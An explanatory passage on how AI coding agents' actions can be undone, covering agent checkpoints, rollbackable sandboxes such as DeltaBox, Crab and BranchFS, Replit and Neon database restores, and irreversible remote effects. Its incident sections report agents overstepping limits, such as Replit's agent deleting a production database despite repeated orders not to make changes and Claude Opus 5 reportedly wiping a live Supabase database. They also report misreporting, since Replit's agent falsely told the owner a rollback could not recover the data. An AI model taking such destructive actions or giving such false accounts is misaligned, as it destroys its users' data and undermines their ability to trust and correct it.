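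If the account is accurate, Claude Code's rewind couldn't have restored the files because a script deleted them. Reading the command wouldn't have helped much either, because the damage depended on where 614 folders led.

Reddit commenters blamed the developer for not pushing the project to a remote repository. That would have saved whatever the developer had pushed, but possibly only a small part of the total. The 7,221 paths in the index amount to about 15% of the 48,218 live files. (The missing files may include some of Git's own storage, so Git may have covered a larger share of the actual work.)

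A shadow repository outside the project might have survived, but it could have restored the live files only if it had included them. Hermes Agent, for example, would have skipped the folder if it held both the live files and the test copy, because together they exceed the agent's limit of 50,000 files. Hermes also leaves out files over 10 MB, and a collection of historical market data could easily contain some.

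The best chance of recovering everything would have been a backup or snapshot of the whole disk from before the job. Some commenters suggested Windows Shadow Copy, which can recover earlier versions of files if Windows has already saved them. A file system like YoloFS could also have held back the deletions, but it runs on Linux and the developer used Windows.

### The first two changes in the shop

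Any of these agents should be able to restore `models.py` if the owner has switched the feature on. Whether they can restore the test data depends on the details.

In Cline, the owner can edit the original request and select "Restore All", which returns the files to the checkpoint at that message and then sends the edited request. This should recover both the old `models.py` and the test data. Restoring the checkpoint between the two tool calls instead would bring back the test data but keep the discount field.

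Gemini CLI should also recover both, but only because the agent happened to edit a file before it deleted the folder, and Gemini CLI saved the whole project just before that edit. In Hermes Agent, the owner would probably need `--all`. Kiro CLI might recover the folder, but its documentation is too inconsistent for the owner to count on that. Docker Agent has no copy of the folder if `.gitignore` lists it.

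With ordinary Git, the owner can recover the test data only if an earlier commit contains it. In every case, the development server that the agent started next keeps running after the restore.

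## Sandboxes that can be rolled back, with their files and running programs

To undo the launch of the development server as well, software has to save and restore running programs together with the files they use. A sandbox is a good place to do this because the programs the agent starts stay inside one container or virtual machine. But many sandboxes only confine the agent and can't be rolled back to an earlier state.

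### Confinement and reversibility

Suppose the shop's agent runs in a container that can reach only the project folder on the owner's machine. If the agent runs `rm -r old_test_data`, it deletes the owner's real folder. The container protects the owner's photos and SSH keys from a badly written command, but it has no copy of the test data.

If the container holds its own copy of the project instead, the owner can throw that copy away, and the real folder is unchanged. This undoes every file change and stops every program in the container, without any checkpoints. But the owner can only go back to the beginning. After two hours of good work and one mistake, they have to repeat the two hours or pick out the good files by hand. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) crashed sandboxes at a random point in each task, and starting over made some sets of tasks take up to 1.67 times as long.

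A sandbox with snapshots can return to any saved point. Agent Sandbox, a project for running agents on Kubernetes clusters, provides disposable sandboxes by default, but a developer can also pause one, saving its files and memory, and resume it later. This feature is mainly meant to avoid paying for idle sandboxes, but a rollback needs the same kind of saved state.

### Why memory has to go back with the files

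Suppose the agent also creates `discount_badge.html`, a template for the product page. When the development server starts, it stores a list of all templates in memory. If the owner then restores only the files, the template disappears from the disk but stays on the server's list. The next visit to a product page fails because the server tries to open a file that no longer exists, even though the code on the disk is the same code that worked before.

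Restarting a small server fixes this, but a restart takes longer if the program has loaded a lot of data or built up results over many steps. In one comparison, Dong and colleagues restored the files from a copy, restarted the agent's program and repeated its earlier actions. This took 14.2 seconds on average, of which copying the files took only 4%.

How much it matters to restore running programs depends on the task. Wu and colleagues recorded agents solving tasks, replayed each recording with one crash, and restored the conversation and files but no running programs. On SWE-bench, where agents fix reported bugs in existing software projects, every task still succeeded, so restoring the files is probably enough for a lot of ordinary bug fixing. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that often involve background programs, only 28% succeeded with Claude Code and 42% with another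 agent.

A capable model doesn't necessarily repair the difference. In a smaller test with 50 Terminal-Bench tasks, restoring the conversation and files led to success in 48% of replays, but only 34% of runs with a live model. Wu and colleagues explain that an agent may notice something is missing and try to fix it, which takes the run further from its original course.

These tests measure what happens when programs are lost in a crash. After a deliberate rollback, an old program may keep running and carry newer information into the restored project. *Safe to Resume?* counted both kinds of mismatch after rollbacks to a random checkpoint. Cline's restores left out relevant internal state in 284 of 347 runs. E2B, a cloud service that saves a sandbox's files and memory together, did so in none.

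### Layers, process images and whole machines

Many containers store their files in an *overlay file system*, which stacks several folders and shows them to programs as one. The lower layers are read-only, and the top layer is writable. When a program opens a file, the system searches from the top down and uses the first version it finds. When a program changes a file from a lower layer, the system copies the file to the top layer and changes the copy. When a program deletes a file from a lower layer, the system puts a marker in the top layer that hides it.

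The usual Linux tool for saving and restoring running programs is CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace). It writes a process's memory, list of open files and other details to disk, and can later rebuild the process from this image. It can do the same for a process and all the processes it has started.

Process checkpoints take much longer than file snapshots because CRIU must write out the memory. On a fast server, Wu and colleagues took snapshots with the copy-on-write file system ZFS in at most 22 milliseconds. When they saved 64 processes at the same time, each with 1 GB of memory, CRIU took 47 seconds. Saving a single small process is much faster, but companies that host agents may run dozens of sandboxes on one machine.

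Another option is to save the whole virtual machine, including its operating system. E2B does this when the developer's program requests a snapshot. It pauses the sandbox, saves its files and memory, and then resumes it. The snapshot lasts until somebody deletes it.

Restoring an E2B snapshot starts a new sandbox and doesn't change the old one. One snapshot can start any number of sandboxes, which is useful for trying several solutions. But the development server would keep running in the old sandbox until the shop's owner, or the program managing the sandboxes, shut that sandbox down. If the harness runs outside the sandbox, restoring the snapshot doesn't rewind the conversation.

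CubeSandbox, from Tencent Cloud, also saves virtual machines with their files and memory. Both systems use incremental snapshots to avoid storing unchanged data again, but they still have to pause the machine for each snapshot and get a whole machine running again for each restore.

### How DeltaBox takes a checkpoint

DeltaBox (Dong et al.) restores programs and files inside a virtual machine that keeps running. An agent changes little at each step, so DeltaBox saves only the changes since the previous checkpoint.

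An overlay file system could make each checkpoint by freezing the top layer and putting a new one above it. But Linux's standard version, OverlayFS, fixes the list of layers when the system attaches the folder. DeltaBox would have to detach the folder to change the list, and it can't do that while the agent has files open there. Restarting the agent's program each time would take between 0.4 and 17 seconds. Dong and colleagues therefore modified OverlayFS to switch layers while programs are using the files.

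DeltaBox saves a running program's memory with *fork*, a Linux operation in which a process creates a near-identical copy of itself. Forking is fast because the two processes share memory by copy-on-write, which copies a piece of memory only when one of them changes it.

A checkpoint works as follows:

1. The agent's program in the sandbox finishes an action and pauses. The next request to the model is already on its way.
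2. The program forks. DeltaBox freezes the copy and keeps it as a *template*.
3. DeltaBox makes the current top layer of the file system read-only and adds an empty writable layer.
4. In the background, CRIU saves the template to disk. It writes only the memory that has changed since the previous image.

DeltaBox makes a checkpoint available for restoring only after it has captured both the files and the process. If a crash interrupts the capture, nobody can restore the incomplete checkpoint.

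In the shop example, suppose layer 1 contains the project before the turn. DeltaBox takes a checkpoint, which freezes layer 1 and adds layer 2. The agent edits `models.py`, and the new version goes into layer 2. Another checkpoint freezes layer 2 and adds layer 3. The agent then deletes the test data, which puts a marker in layer 3 to record the deletion. To undo only the deletion, DeltaBox combines layers 1 and 2 with a new empty layer. To undo the edit as well, it uses layer 1 and a new empty layer. DeltaBox doesn't have to copy any files back, and switching layers takes the same time no matter how old the checkpoint is.

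### How DeltaBox restores a checkpoint

To roll back, DeltaBox stops the agent's current program, switches the file system to the saved layers, and forks a new program from the template. The template stays frozen, so DeltaBox can reuse it.

Linux can create the new process while the layers are changing, but DeltaBox gives it no commands until the switch is complete. Otherwise, a program with memory from before the edit might read the abandoned version of `models.py`.

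After a switch, a program could still be connected to an old layer's version of a file it already had open, so DeltaBox numbers each switch. When the program next uses the file, the file system compares the file's number with the current one and looks the file up again if they differ. If the file existed only in a discarded layer, the program can keep using a nameless copy, but the file doesn't reappear in the project folder.

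Frozen templates take up memory. Without a limit, memory use grew to 4.7 times its starting level within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can therefore remove the least recently used templates and rebuild those processes from their CRIU images when needed. Rebuilding a process is slower than using its template, though CRIU saves some time by starting the process before loading most of its memory, which it loads only as the process uses it.

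DeltaBox also needs the CRIU image if other threads or child processes are running at the time of the checkpoint, because a fork copies only one thread of one process. The shop's checkpoint before the turn can use a template, since the development server isn't running yet. A checkpoint taken after the server starts would need CRIU to bring the server back as well.

The agent's connection to the model would also cause problems, because a copied process can't simply take over a half-finished network exchange. DeltaBox keeps these connections in a separate process that it doesn't roll back.

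### Checkpoint and restore times in tree search

Dong and colleagues tested DeltaBox on *tree search*, in which an agent tries several continuations from one state, judges the results, and goes back to try others. They recorded searches on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench tasks. Each search averaged 26.4 checkpoints and 27.8 restores, far more than a person would normally use. The table gives mean times from their tests.

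| System | What it restores | Checkpoint | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | The agent's processes and the task's files | 10.83 ms, during model inference | 1.86 ms with a template; 9.29 ms with CRIU |
| CRIU with file copies | The agent's processes and the task's files | 567.6 ms | 609.5 ms |
| CubeSandbox | The whole virtual machine | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
| E2B | The whole virtual machine | 1072.0 ms | 424.7 ms |

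DeltaBox does its checkpoint work while the agent waits for the model, so checkpoints didn't delay the agent in this test. Across 12 searches that Dong and colleagues replayed on all three sandboxes, saving and restoring state took 39–51% of the total time with E2B and CubeSandbox, and 1–2% with DeltaBox.

For E2B, 71% of the lost time came from checkpoints. Ordinary users are also more likely to notice slow checkpoints than slow rollbacks. Someone who rolls back once won't care whether it takes 2 or 425 milliseconds, but a sandbox that pauses for about a second after each tool call adds more than three and a half minutes to a 200-call turn, even if the user never rolls back.

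The comparison isn't entirely fair to E2B and CubeSandbox, because they restore more than DeltaBox, which doesn't roll back the virtual machine's operating system kernel or any files outside the folder it manages. If the agent changed a settings file in its home folder, an E2B snapshot would recover the old version, but DeltaBox might not. Dong and colleagues also ran E2B and CubeSandbox on their own server, so customers of the hosted services may see different times.

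### Deciding when a checkpoint is needed

DeltaBox makes each checkpoint faster. Crab, the system that Wu and colleagues built, skips the checkpoints that would save nothing new. Agents spend many steps reading files or searching code, and more than 75% of the steps in their recordings changed nothing that a later restore would need. (They call each step a turn. A step here is one reply from the model and the tool calls that follow from it.)

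The text of a command is a poor guide here, as it was for spotting deletions. Shell commands made up 60.4% of the tool calls in the Terminal-Bench recordings. Only 5.3% of these commands contained a symbol that redirects output, for example into a file, and 1.0% explicitly started something in the background.

DeltaBox has an optional feature that does rely on the text of commands. It skips the process checkpoint when every command is on a list of read-only commands such as `cat` and `grep`. In case one of them writes to a file, DeltaBox still freezes the top file layer if anything in it has changed.

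Crab instead watches what commands do. Small monitoring programs in the Linux kernel record when a process creates, changes, renames or deletes a file. Crab also checks which processes have started or ended, and whether the memory of the surviving ones has changed. At the end of each step, it compares the result with the last checkpoint. It takes a ZFS snapshot if files have changed, uses CRIU if processes have changed, and does nothing if neither has.

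Crab saves a step only if it leaves a lasting change. Nearly every shell command starts a process that ends a moment later, so counting those processes would make Crab save almost every step.

Since Crab saves files and processes separately, each checkpoint is a pair of the latest versions. If P0 and F0 are the processes and files before the shop's turn, the checkpoints would look roughly like this:

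| Step | Lasting change in the sandbox | State a restore can return to |
|---|---|---|
| Before the turn | None | P0 and F0 |
| Edit `models.py` | Files | P0 and F1 |
| Delete the test data | Files | P0 and F2 |
| Start the server | Processes, and files if it writes a log | P1 and F2, or P1 and F3 |
| Update the prices | Probably none | Same as after the previous step |
| Send the email | Probably none | Same as after the previous step |

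To a monitor inside the machine, changing the shop's prices looks much like reading a web page. Crab would probably skip both of the last two steps, although they are the hardest to undo. (The running server may change some of its own memory in the meantime and cause a process checkpoint, but that checkpoint wouldn't contain the old prices.)

Like DeltaBox, Crab does most of the remaining work while the agent waits for the model. It sits between the agent and the model provider, and starts saving when the agent sends its next request. If the model replies before Crab has finished, Crab briefly holds back the reply so the agent can't change anything before the checkpoint is complete.

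Wu and colleagues checked Crab's monitoring against 2,063 steps they had labelled by hand. Crab detected every relevant change and took only 34 unnecessary file snapshots. All the steps came from one agent on one benchmark, but this is still a good result, because one missed change could make a later restore wrong.

In the crash tests, every task recovered with Crab, and the runs took at most 1.9% longer than uninterrupted ones. Crab skipped saving after up to 87% of steps. By comparison, saving all files and processes after every step made Claude Code's tasks take 3.78 times as long when 96 sandboxes shared one machine.

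Rollback can also replace difficult clean-up work. In one recorded run, an agent tried to start a virtual machine using QEMU. A failed attempt left behind a process that the agent couldn't stop, which blocked a network port for about three minutes. Restoring the sandbox to an earlier checkpoint would have removed the process. Wu and colleagues estimate that an agent with a rollback tool could have finished in 307 seconds rather than 434. They replaced the clean-up steps in the recording with one-second restores, so the estimate assumes that the agent would have recognized each mistake and chosen the right checkpoint.

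### Trying changes in a branch

DeltaBox and Crab let the agent change the current state and can restore the old one. BranchFS, a file system that Wang and Zheng describe in *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026), keeps the agent's changes separate from the project until a program or person accepts them. YoloFS, from the previous section, works similarly, but BranchFS is mainly for trying several solutions at once.

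BranchFS divides the work into three stages. In the *fork* stage, it creates one or more branches of the project, each with its own empty layer for changes. In the *explore* stage, the agent works in a branch and sees the project with that branch's changes, but not those from other branches. In the last stage, the agent either *commits* the branch, which applies its changes to the project, or *aborts* it, which discards them.

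The shop's owner could have three agents add the discount field in different ways and keep the first version that passes the tests. When one branch commits, BranchFS invalidates the other two, because they started from a version of the project that is no longer current. A library that comes with BranchFS can also wait for all the attempts to finish, then commit the one with the highest score. BranchFS can't yet combine the good parts of two branches.

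While any BranchFS branch exists, the original project is read-only. With file checkpoints and folder snapshots, going back erases any correction the user has made in the meantime. BranchFS avoids this by not letting the user edit the original until the agent has finished, which is fine for a short experiment but annoying for someone who wants to work alongside the agent.

Branches are quick to create because BranchFS doesn't copy the project. Creating one on a laptop processor took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the folder had 100 files or 10,000. Committing 1 MB of changes took 2.1 milliseconds. BranchFS copies a whole file when an agent first changes it, which is slow for very large files but hardly matters for source code. It works without administrator rights, so it's easier to adopt than a modified OverlayFS.

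BranchFS handles only files. Wang and Zheng propose a new Linux function, `branch()`, that would start processes together with a branch and stop them when the branch ends, but they hadn't implemented it when the paper was published. If the shop's agent had worked in a branch, aborting it would discard the edit and the deletion, but the owner would have to stop the development server separately.

An agent can also leave a branch by accident. If the project contains a symlink with an absolute path that points outside the branch, an agent that follows it reaches the real file. The developer who reported losing 48,218 files described a similar problem with Windows junctions. The branch also stops protecting the old files once it is committed. To keep the option of rolling back, the owner could put the agent's branch inside another branch and commit the outer one later.

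Developers may not want to tie their agents to one of these systems. DAPLab's *statefork give agents a rewind button* (2026) presents StateFork, which gives agents a common set of branching commands that can work with different checkpoint systems. Researchers could also compare those systems more easily by running the same agent on each. StateFork can't restore anything the underlying system hasn't saved.

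### Where the sandbox ends

What a sandbox restores depends partly on how the owner set it up. If the project folder is on the owner's disk and the sandbox only has access to it, a snapshot of the sandbox may not include the folder. If the shop's database ran inside the virtual machine, restoring the machine would return the prices to their old values. But the database is hosted elsewhere, so the sandbox contains at most a copy of the request and the reply.

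Dong and colleagues say that DeltaBox doesn't undo changes on remote systems. After a restore, the agent can repeat a package download or a request to the model without much harm, but undoing a change to a remote database requires support from the service that runs it. Wang and Zheng likewise note that aborting a branch doesn't undo anything the agent has done over the network.

In the E2B tests in *Safe to Resume?*, the snapshots captured all the relevant state inside the sandbox, but in 55 of the 347 runs, something outside it that the restored state depended on had changed. PLANARIAN, by Guo and colleagues, combines CRIU and ZFS snapshots with a way to undo remote changes. A later section discusses it further.

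For the shop, a virtual machine snapshot from just before the turn should undo the first three changes if the project is inside the sandbox. The old `models.py` and the test data come back, and the restored machine has no development server running. But the hosted database still has the agent's prices, and the test email is still in the recipient's inbox.

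## Databases that can be restored along with the code

The shop's prices are in a hosted database, so neither a file checkpoint nor a sandbox snapshot can restore them. The company that runs the database may be able to restore them if its storage keeps enough history. Replit, a website for building apps with an AI agent and publishing them, connects this kind of storage to its agent's checkpoints, so one rollback can restore both code and data.

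### Why old code may not work with newer data

If the shop's owner restores `models.py` but not the database, the shop still runs, but at the discounted prices. Changes to a database's *schema*, the structure of its tables and columns, cause more obvious failures. If the agent had also added a required `discount` column, the old code wouldn't fill it in, and the database would reject the next product the owner tried to add. If the agent had renamed `price` to `list_price`, product pages would fail because the old code would query a column that no longer exists. When the owner later asks for the discount field again, the new migration might fail because the column is already there.

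Landgraf and Soto (2025) warn in *Build Checkpoints For Your Agent Using Neon Snapshots* that rolling back an app's code without its database can cause broken queries, failed migrations and mismatched data. Restoring only the database can leave the new code querying a column that no longer exists.

### What a Replit checkpoint contains

According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a checkpoint includes the project's files, installed packages and settings, the conversation with the agent, the agent's memory of the project, and the database's schema and data. Most of the tools in earlier sections save less. Folder snapshots, for example, often leave out installed packages.

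The agent creates checkpoints at milestones, such as after it finishes a feature or before it tries to fix a serious error. The agent's whole turn for the shop might therefore fall between two checkpoints, in which case the owner couldn't undo the price update without also undoing the edit to `models.py`.

A rollback removes everything that came after the checkpoint, including the user's own code edits. A user who has gone back too far can roll forward to a later checkpoint. Once they make new changes, the later checkpoints become part of an alternate branch of the project's history.

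Replit's documentation is inconsistent about whether a rollback restores the database by default. *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* tells users to select "Database" under "Additional rollback options", because a rollback otherwise leaves the database unchanged. A newer Replit page describes a confirmation dialog for rolling back the files, the development database and the agent's memory together. A user who confirms without reading the dialog could easily lose test data they wanted to keep or end up with old code and a new database.

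### The storage underneath

*Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine* (Brewster and Chávez) traces these features to storage that Replit released in 2023, before it had an agent that needed them. Replit originally wanted the storage to make it easier for developers to copy projects and experiment.

An earlier Replit engineering post explains how the storage works. Each project has a copy-on-write virtual disk, whose contents Replit keeps in Google's cloud storage in 16 MiB blocks. Each snapshot is a list of blocks called a *manifest*, so Replit can copy a project by copying only its manifest. To limit storage, Replit keeps fewer manifests the further back they go.

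Replit also has to save the disk at the right moment. A file system often makes one change in several steps, and a copy taken partway through may be unusable. When Replit's engineers cut network connections at random in tests, file systems became corrupted within seconds. The storage servers now detect the sequence of writes that completes a group of file system changes, and save the disk only at those points. If a connection drops, they discard any writes made after the last safe point.

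A database can use the same mechanism because its data is also stored as blocks on a disk. Freedman (2025), in *Lessons from Replit and Tiger Data on Storage for Agentic Experimentation*, notes that Replit didn't have to modify the database software. Freedman, whose company sells a competing system with 4-kilobyte blocks, also points out that changing 4 kilobytes of data can mean writing a whole 16-megabyte block, about 4,000 times as much. This could be a problem for a busy database with small changes scattered across the disk, but it should matter much less for a database with a few test products.

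### Reopening a database with Neon

Neon is a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases. Its storage saves each change separately and keeps the earlier data for a limited time. If an agent changes a price from 19.98 to 13.99 at 14:05, a *branch* of the database as it was at 14:00 contains 19.98, while the live database still contains 13.99. Branches are copy-on-write too, so changes made to a branch don't affect the live database.

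Soto (2025), in *Replit App History*, describes how Replit used these branches to preview an old checkpoint:

1. Replit asks Neon for a branch of the database at the exact time of the checkpoint.
2. Neon starts a temporary server for the branch, and the preview connects to it.
3. Replit loads the code and the agent's memory from the same checkpoint, then builds the app and runs it.

The user can then try the old version before deciding whether to give up the newer one. If they choose the old version, Replit replaces the current database with the branch. At the time, Neon typically kept up to seven days of history for this.

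Since 4 December 2025, Replit has run new development databases on Helium, its own database service. Replit's *Database Upgrade* describes how the company automatically moves older ones to Helium. Replit says the databases behind published apps still run on Neon.

Other companies can build something similar with Neon's *snapshots*, which save the database at a chosen moment. In Landgraf and Soto's demonstration, the program takes a snapshot after each prompt and stores its identifier alongside the matching version of the app. To go back, the program looks up the identifier, restores that snapshot through Neon, and shows the app only after the restore finishes.

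The demonstration sensibly stores the snapshot identifiers in a second database. If they were in the app's own database, restoring an old snapshot would also delete the record of every later one. But the demonstration takes snapshots of the production database and restores them over it, which works well as long as only the agent writes to it. With real customers, every restore would also remove any changes they had made since the snapshot.

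### Development and production

Replit avoids this by giving each published app two databases. The agent and the owner experiment with the development database, while the published app stores its customers' data in the production database. The workspace and the published app both find their database through a setting called `DATABASE_URL`, which has a different value in each. The agent can usually read production data through a read-only copy, but can't change it.

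A checkpoint rollback in Replit restores only the development database. For the production database, Replit offers point-in-time restore, which returns it to any second within a set period. Paid plans also include daily backups, but the owner has to turn them on.

| What the owner restores | How far back | What happens to the code | Can the owner reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development database, by checkpoint | Agent checkpoints within the available history | It goes back too | Yes, by rolling forward to a later checkpoint |
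| Production database, to a point in time | 7 days by default; 28 days optional on Pro, Teams and Enterprise | It stays as it is | No, only a restore to an even earlier point is possible |
| Production database, from a daily backup | 7 days on Core; up to 28 on Pro, Teams and Enterprise | It stays as it is | Only with help from Replit's support staff |

Replit's older *Data recovery* page lists 28 days of history for Pro and Teams customers. Under the newer rules the default is seven days, so someone who discovers damage after two weeks can't use a point-in-time restore unless they had already chosen the longer period. Owners can also shorten the period to as little as six hours, or turn the feature off to save on storage.

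The agent can still affect production indirectly. When the owner publishes the app, Replit applies the agent's schema changes from the development database to the production database. It first flags changes that could delete data, lets the owner test the app on a copy, and waits for approval. If the agent renamed a column and the owner doesn't confirm the rename when asked, Replit drops that column's data. These steps do little to protect an owner who approves everything without reading it.

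The published code also writes to the production database, and the agent may have written that code. A mistake in the shop's new code that calculates discounts can damage live prices, even though the agent never had permission to change them.

### What restoring to 14:00 costs at 15:00

Suppose that happens. At 14:00 the shop's prices are correct and its latest order is number 1000. The owner publishes the discount code at 14:05, and it cuts every price by 30%. Customers place 40 more orders, numbered 1001 to 1040, before the owner notices at 15:00 and restores the database to its 14:00 state.

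The prices are right again, but the shop has lost its record of the 40 orders. The customers still have their confirmation emails, and the payment company has charged their cards. The shop's stock counts also go back up, so it may sell products it has already promised to somebody. The restore also resets the counter for order numbers, so the next customer may receive number 1001, which another customer already has.

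Restoring to 14:04:59 would save any orders from the first five minutes, but those from the other 55 minutes would still be lost. Choosing the exact second doesn't help much here, because most of the loss comes from how long the owner took to notice. Restoring a daily backup from midnight would lose 15 hours of data.

The faulty code also has to be removed, or it may cut the prices again. Replit recommends restoring the database first, then rolling back to the matching checkpoint and publishing again. In this example, the faulty code would keep running until the earlier version is published, so closing the shop before starting would be safer.

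The owner should also export the new orders before restoring, because they can't return to 15:00 afterwards. They could then add the orders back by hand. An owner with direct access to Neon has a better option. They can create a branch of the database as it was at 14:00 and copy only the old prices into the live database, without touching the new orders.

So restoring the whole database is usually a bad way to fix a wrong price. It makes much more sense after a mistake that destroyed most of the data, because the owner loses an hour of new orders but recovers far more.

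### The database Replit's agent deleted in July 2025

Replit separated development from production after its agent deleted a customer's live data. The customer, Jason Lemkin, founded SaaStr, which runs a community and events for software businesses. He had spent about nine days building an app with the agent. According to SaaStr, the deleted production database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

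Lemkin had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes. But the instructions were only text in the conversation, and the agent still had the access it needed to make changes. The app used the same database for development and live data, which SaaStr says its team hadn't realized.

The agent wrote to Lemkin that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. This explanation is unreliable, since a language model can produce a plausible reason for an action whether or not it was the real one.

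The agent wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed all earlier versions of the database and that a rollback couldn't restore the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes what Lemkin posted on 19 July: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) reported that he had recovered the data manually, but Lemkin's own post is better evidence.

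Soto had described the feature two months earlier, and The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to that documentation. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's claim, he might have given up on data he could restore with a few clicks. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the claim.

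On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company had started separating development and production databases over the weekend. NDTV reported that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025) reports that Replit improved the agent's ability to consult the documentation before answering and planned a chat-only mode in which users could discuss changes without the agent making any.

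SaaStr thought the separation would have prevented the deletion, but doubted that a chat-only mode could enforce a real ban on changes. The separation is probably the most useful of these measures, because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. But it also means that a checkpoint rollback never affects production, so the owner of a damaged live app now needs a point-in-time restore or a backup. In Lemkin's case, one rollback could restore the live data because it was in the same database as the test data.

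### The Supabase database that Claude Opus 5 reportedly reset

Replit's restriction protects only the databases that Replit manages. In July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, direct access to a live database hosted by Supabase, another company. The developer wrote on Reddit that the agent had wiped the whole database within ten minutes. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) lists the case under 28 July and quotes the start of the post. This report, like that of the 48,000 deleted files, rests mainly on one person's account.

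In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), Antipov (2026) reports that the agent was repairing a personal website's database schema with Prisma, a schema management tool. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the address of the live database as the *shadow database*.

Prisma empties the shadow database, a scratch copy, and runs all of the project's migrations in it to work out what the real schema should look like. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, which Prisma published, explains that the tool normally creates this database itself. Hosted services often don't allow that, so the user has to supply a database address, and Prisma empties whatever is there without asking for confirmation.

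In this case it reset all 22 tables. The developer lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison pages, and the site's users and reviews. Prisma then rebuilt the tables from an outdated set of migrations. Two tables disappeared because those migrations didn't include them.

Antipov writes that the agent mistook the live database for a temporary one. That's plausible, but the command shows only that the agent put the wrong address in the shadow database field. It may have misunderstood what a shadow database is, or used the only address it had.

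A filter would also have trouble catching the command, since `diff` sounds as if it only compares things. Madden blames the tool more than the agent, and notes that Prisma's documentation could only warn people not to use the same address twice. The new version, Prisma 8, compares two descriptions of the schema without connecting to a database, so it doesn't need a shadow database. Madden is promoting his company's product, but removing the dangerous step seems better than adding another warning. He admits that Prisma 8 still can't stop an agent that has the database password from connecting directly and deleting everything.

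The developer recovered most of the content from backups and copies stored elsewhere, but still had to rebuild parts of the site. Some owners have no backups to restore from. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) reports that a Cursor agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in April 2026.

### How far Replit's promise holds

*Checkpoints and Rollbacks* first promises that with Replit, "you never have to worry about losing your work," but later warns that a rollback removes all changes made after the checkpoint. If the owner has edited the code by hand since the last checkpoint, rolling forward may not restore those edits, because no later checkpoint contains them.

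For files and development data that the agent has changed, the promise mostly holds. A checkpoint covers both, and the user doesn't have to remember to create it. But Replit says users can restore the development database only "within the available history", so an old checkpoint may not be enough to restore it.

Replit's checkpoints don't cover production data. A separate feature can restore it to a point in the past 7 or 28 days, unless the owner has shortened that period or turned the feature off, but restoring deletes any newer data. If the owner removes the whole production database by mistake, Replit's support staff can recover it for 7 days, after which Replit deletes it permanently.

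An app on Replit can also use an outside database. Replit's instructions mention `SUPABASE_DATABASE_URL` as a sign that an app may be doing so. *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* lists "connected databases" among the things a checkpoint captures, but the newer confirmation dialog mentions only the development database, so a rollback may not restore data stored in Supabase.

Whether the shop's owner can undo the price update therefore depends on which database the agent changed. If it was Replit's development database, restoring a checkpoint from before the turn brings back the old prices, `models.py` and the test data without deleting any customer orders. If it was an outside database holding live orders, the owner has to rely on whatever history its provider keeps, and a full restore would also remove every order placed since the agent's turn.

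## Remote services that offer no way back

A mail service cannot take back the shop's test email, no matter how much history is stored. Researchers on fault-tolerant systems ran into this problem decades before coding agents existed.

### The output commit problem

A fault-tolerant system has to keep working when one of its programs crashes, so the programs save checkpoints, and a crashed program restarts from its latest one. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) explains why this gets harder when the programs send each other messages.

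Suppose program A sends a message to program B, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint it made before sending. B now has a message that, according to A's restored state, A never sent. This can't happen in a run without failures, so the combined state is inconsistent. To fix this, B must also roll back to a point before the message arrived. If B has since sent something to C, C may have to roll back too, and in the worst case every program returns to its start.

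Undoing a sent message only works if the receiver can roll back too. A printer can't take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine can't recover money it has handed to a customer. Elnozahy and colleagues model all such receivers as one "outside world process", which receives messages from the system but never takes part in its recovery.

Before the system sends a message to the outside world, it must make sure it can recover the state it is sending from, even if something crashes later. This is the *output commit problem*, which Elnozahy and colleagues credit to a 1985 paper by Strom and Yemini. A patent on the paper's method, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, describes one solution. Programs inside the system exchange messages without waiting for writes to disk, and each message carries a short record of the earlier ones it depends on. The system holds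 a message to the outside until all the messages it depends on are in storage that survives a crash.

That solves the problem for crashes, but it doesn't help a user who wants to go back. Crash recovery is meant to restore a state in which the message has been sent, whereas the shop's owner wants one in which the agent never sent the email. The owner can restore that state on their own machine, but the result is inconsistent in the sense above because the recipient has an email that the sender's records don't contain. The only way to avoid this is to hold the email back until the owner has accepted the turn, which a later section discusses.

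In practice, whether a hosted database counts as part of the system or the outside world depends on whether its provider offers a way to restore it. Neon does so through branches, so its databases count as part of the system. But a provider can only restore data that it still holds.

### What deletion leaves behind

The table applies this to five things a coding agent might do.

| What the agent did | What somebody can still delete or reverse | What may already have happened |
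|---|---|---|
| Sent an email | The sender's own copy | The recipient has read it, forwarded it or acted on it |
| Made a payment | The amount, through a refund | The recipient has shipped goods; the payer has missed another bill |
| Published a package | The public listing, which stops new downloads from there | Other people have installed the package and run its code |
| Pushed a Git branch | The branch on the server | Colleagues have copied it; an automated system has built and released it |
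| Leaked a password | The file or message containing it | Somebody has copied the password and logged in |

How much deletion achieves depends mostly on who had access and for how long. If the agent pushes a branch to a private server and the owner deletes it a minute later, probably nobody has seen it. Deleting a popular package achieves much less, since every installation is a separate copy on a computer the publisher can't reach. The shop's email is harmless if it went to the owner's address. If the agent had announced the 30% discount to 500 customers, some might have placed orders before the owner noticed, and the owner would have to decide whether to honor the price.

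Deleting a leaked password achieves very little, because anyone with a copy can still log in. Changing the password works better because it makes every copy useless from then on, though it doesn't undo the leak.

A rollback can also hide a problem that the owner still needs to fix. Suppose the agent writes the shop's database password into a settings file and pushes the file to a public repository. Restoring a checkpoint removes the password from the local file but not from the public repository. If the conversation is rolled back too, the owner may not learn that the password was exposed and needs to be changed.

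### Nine seconds at PocketOS

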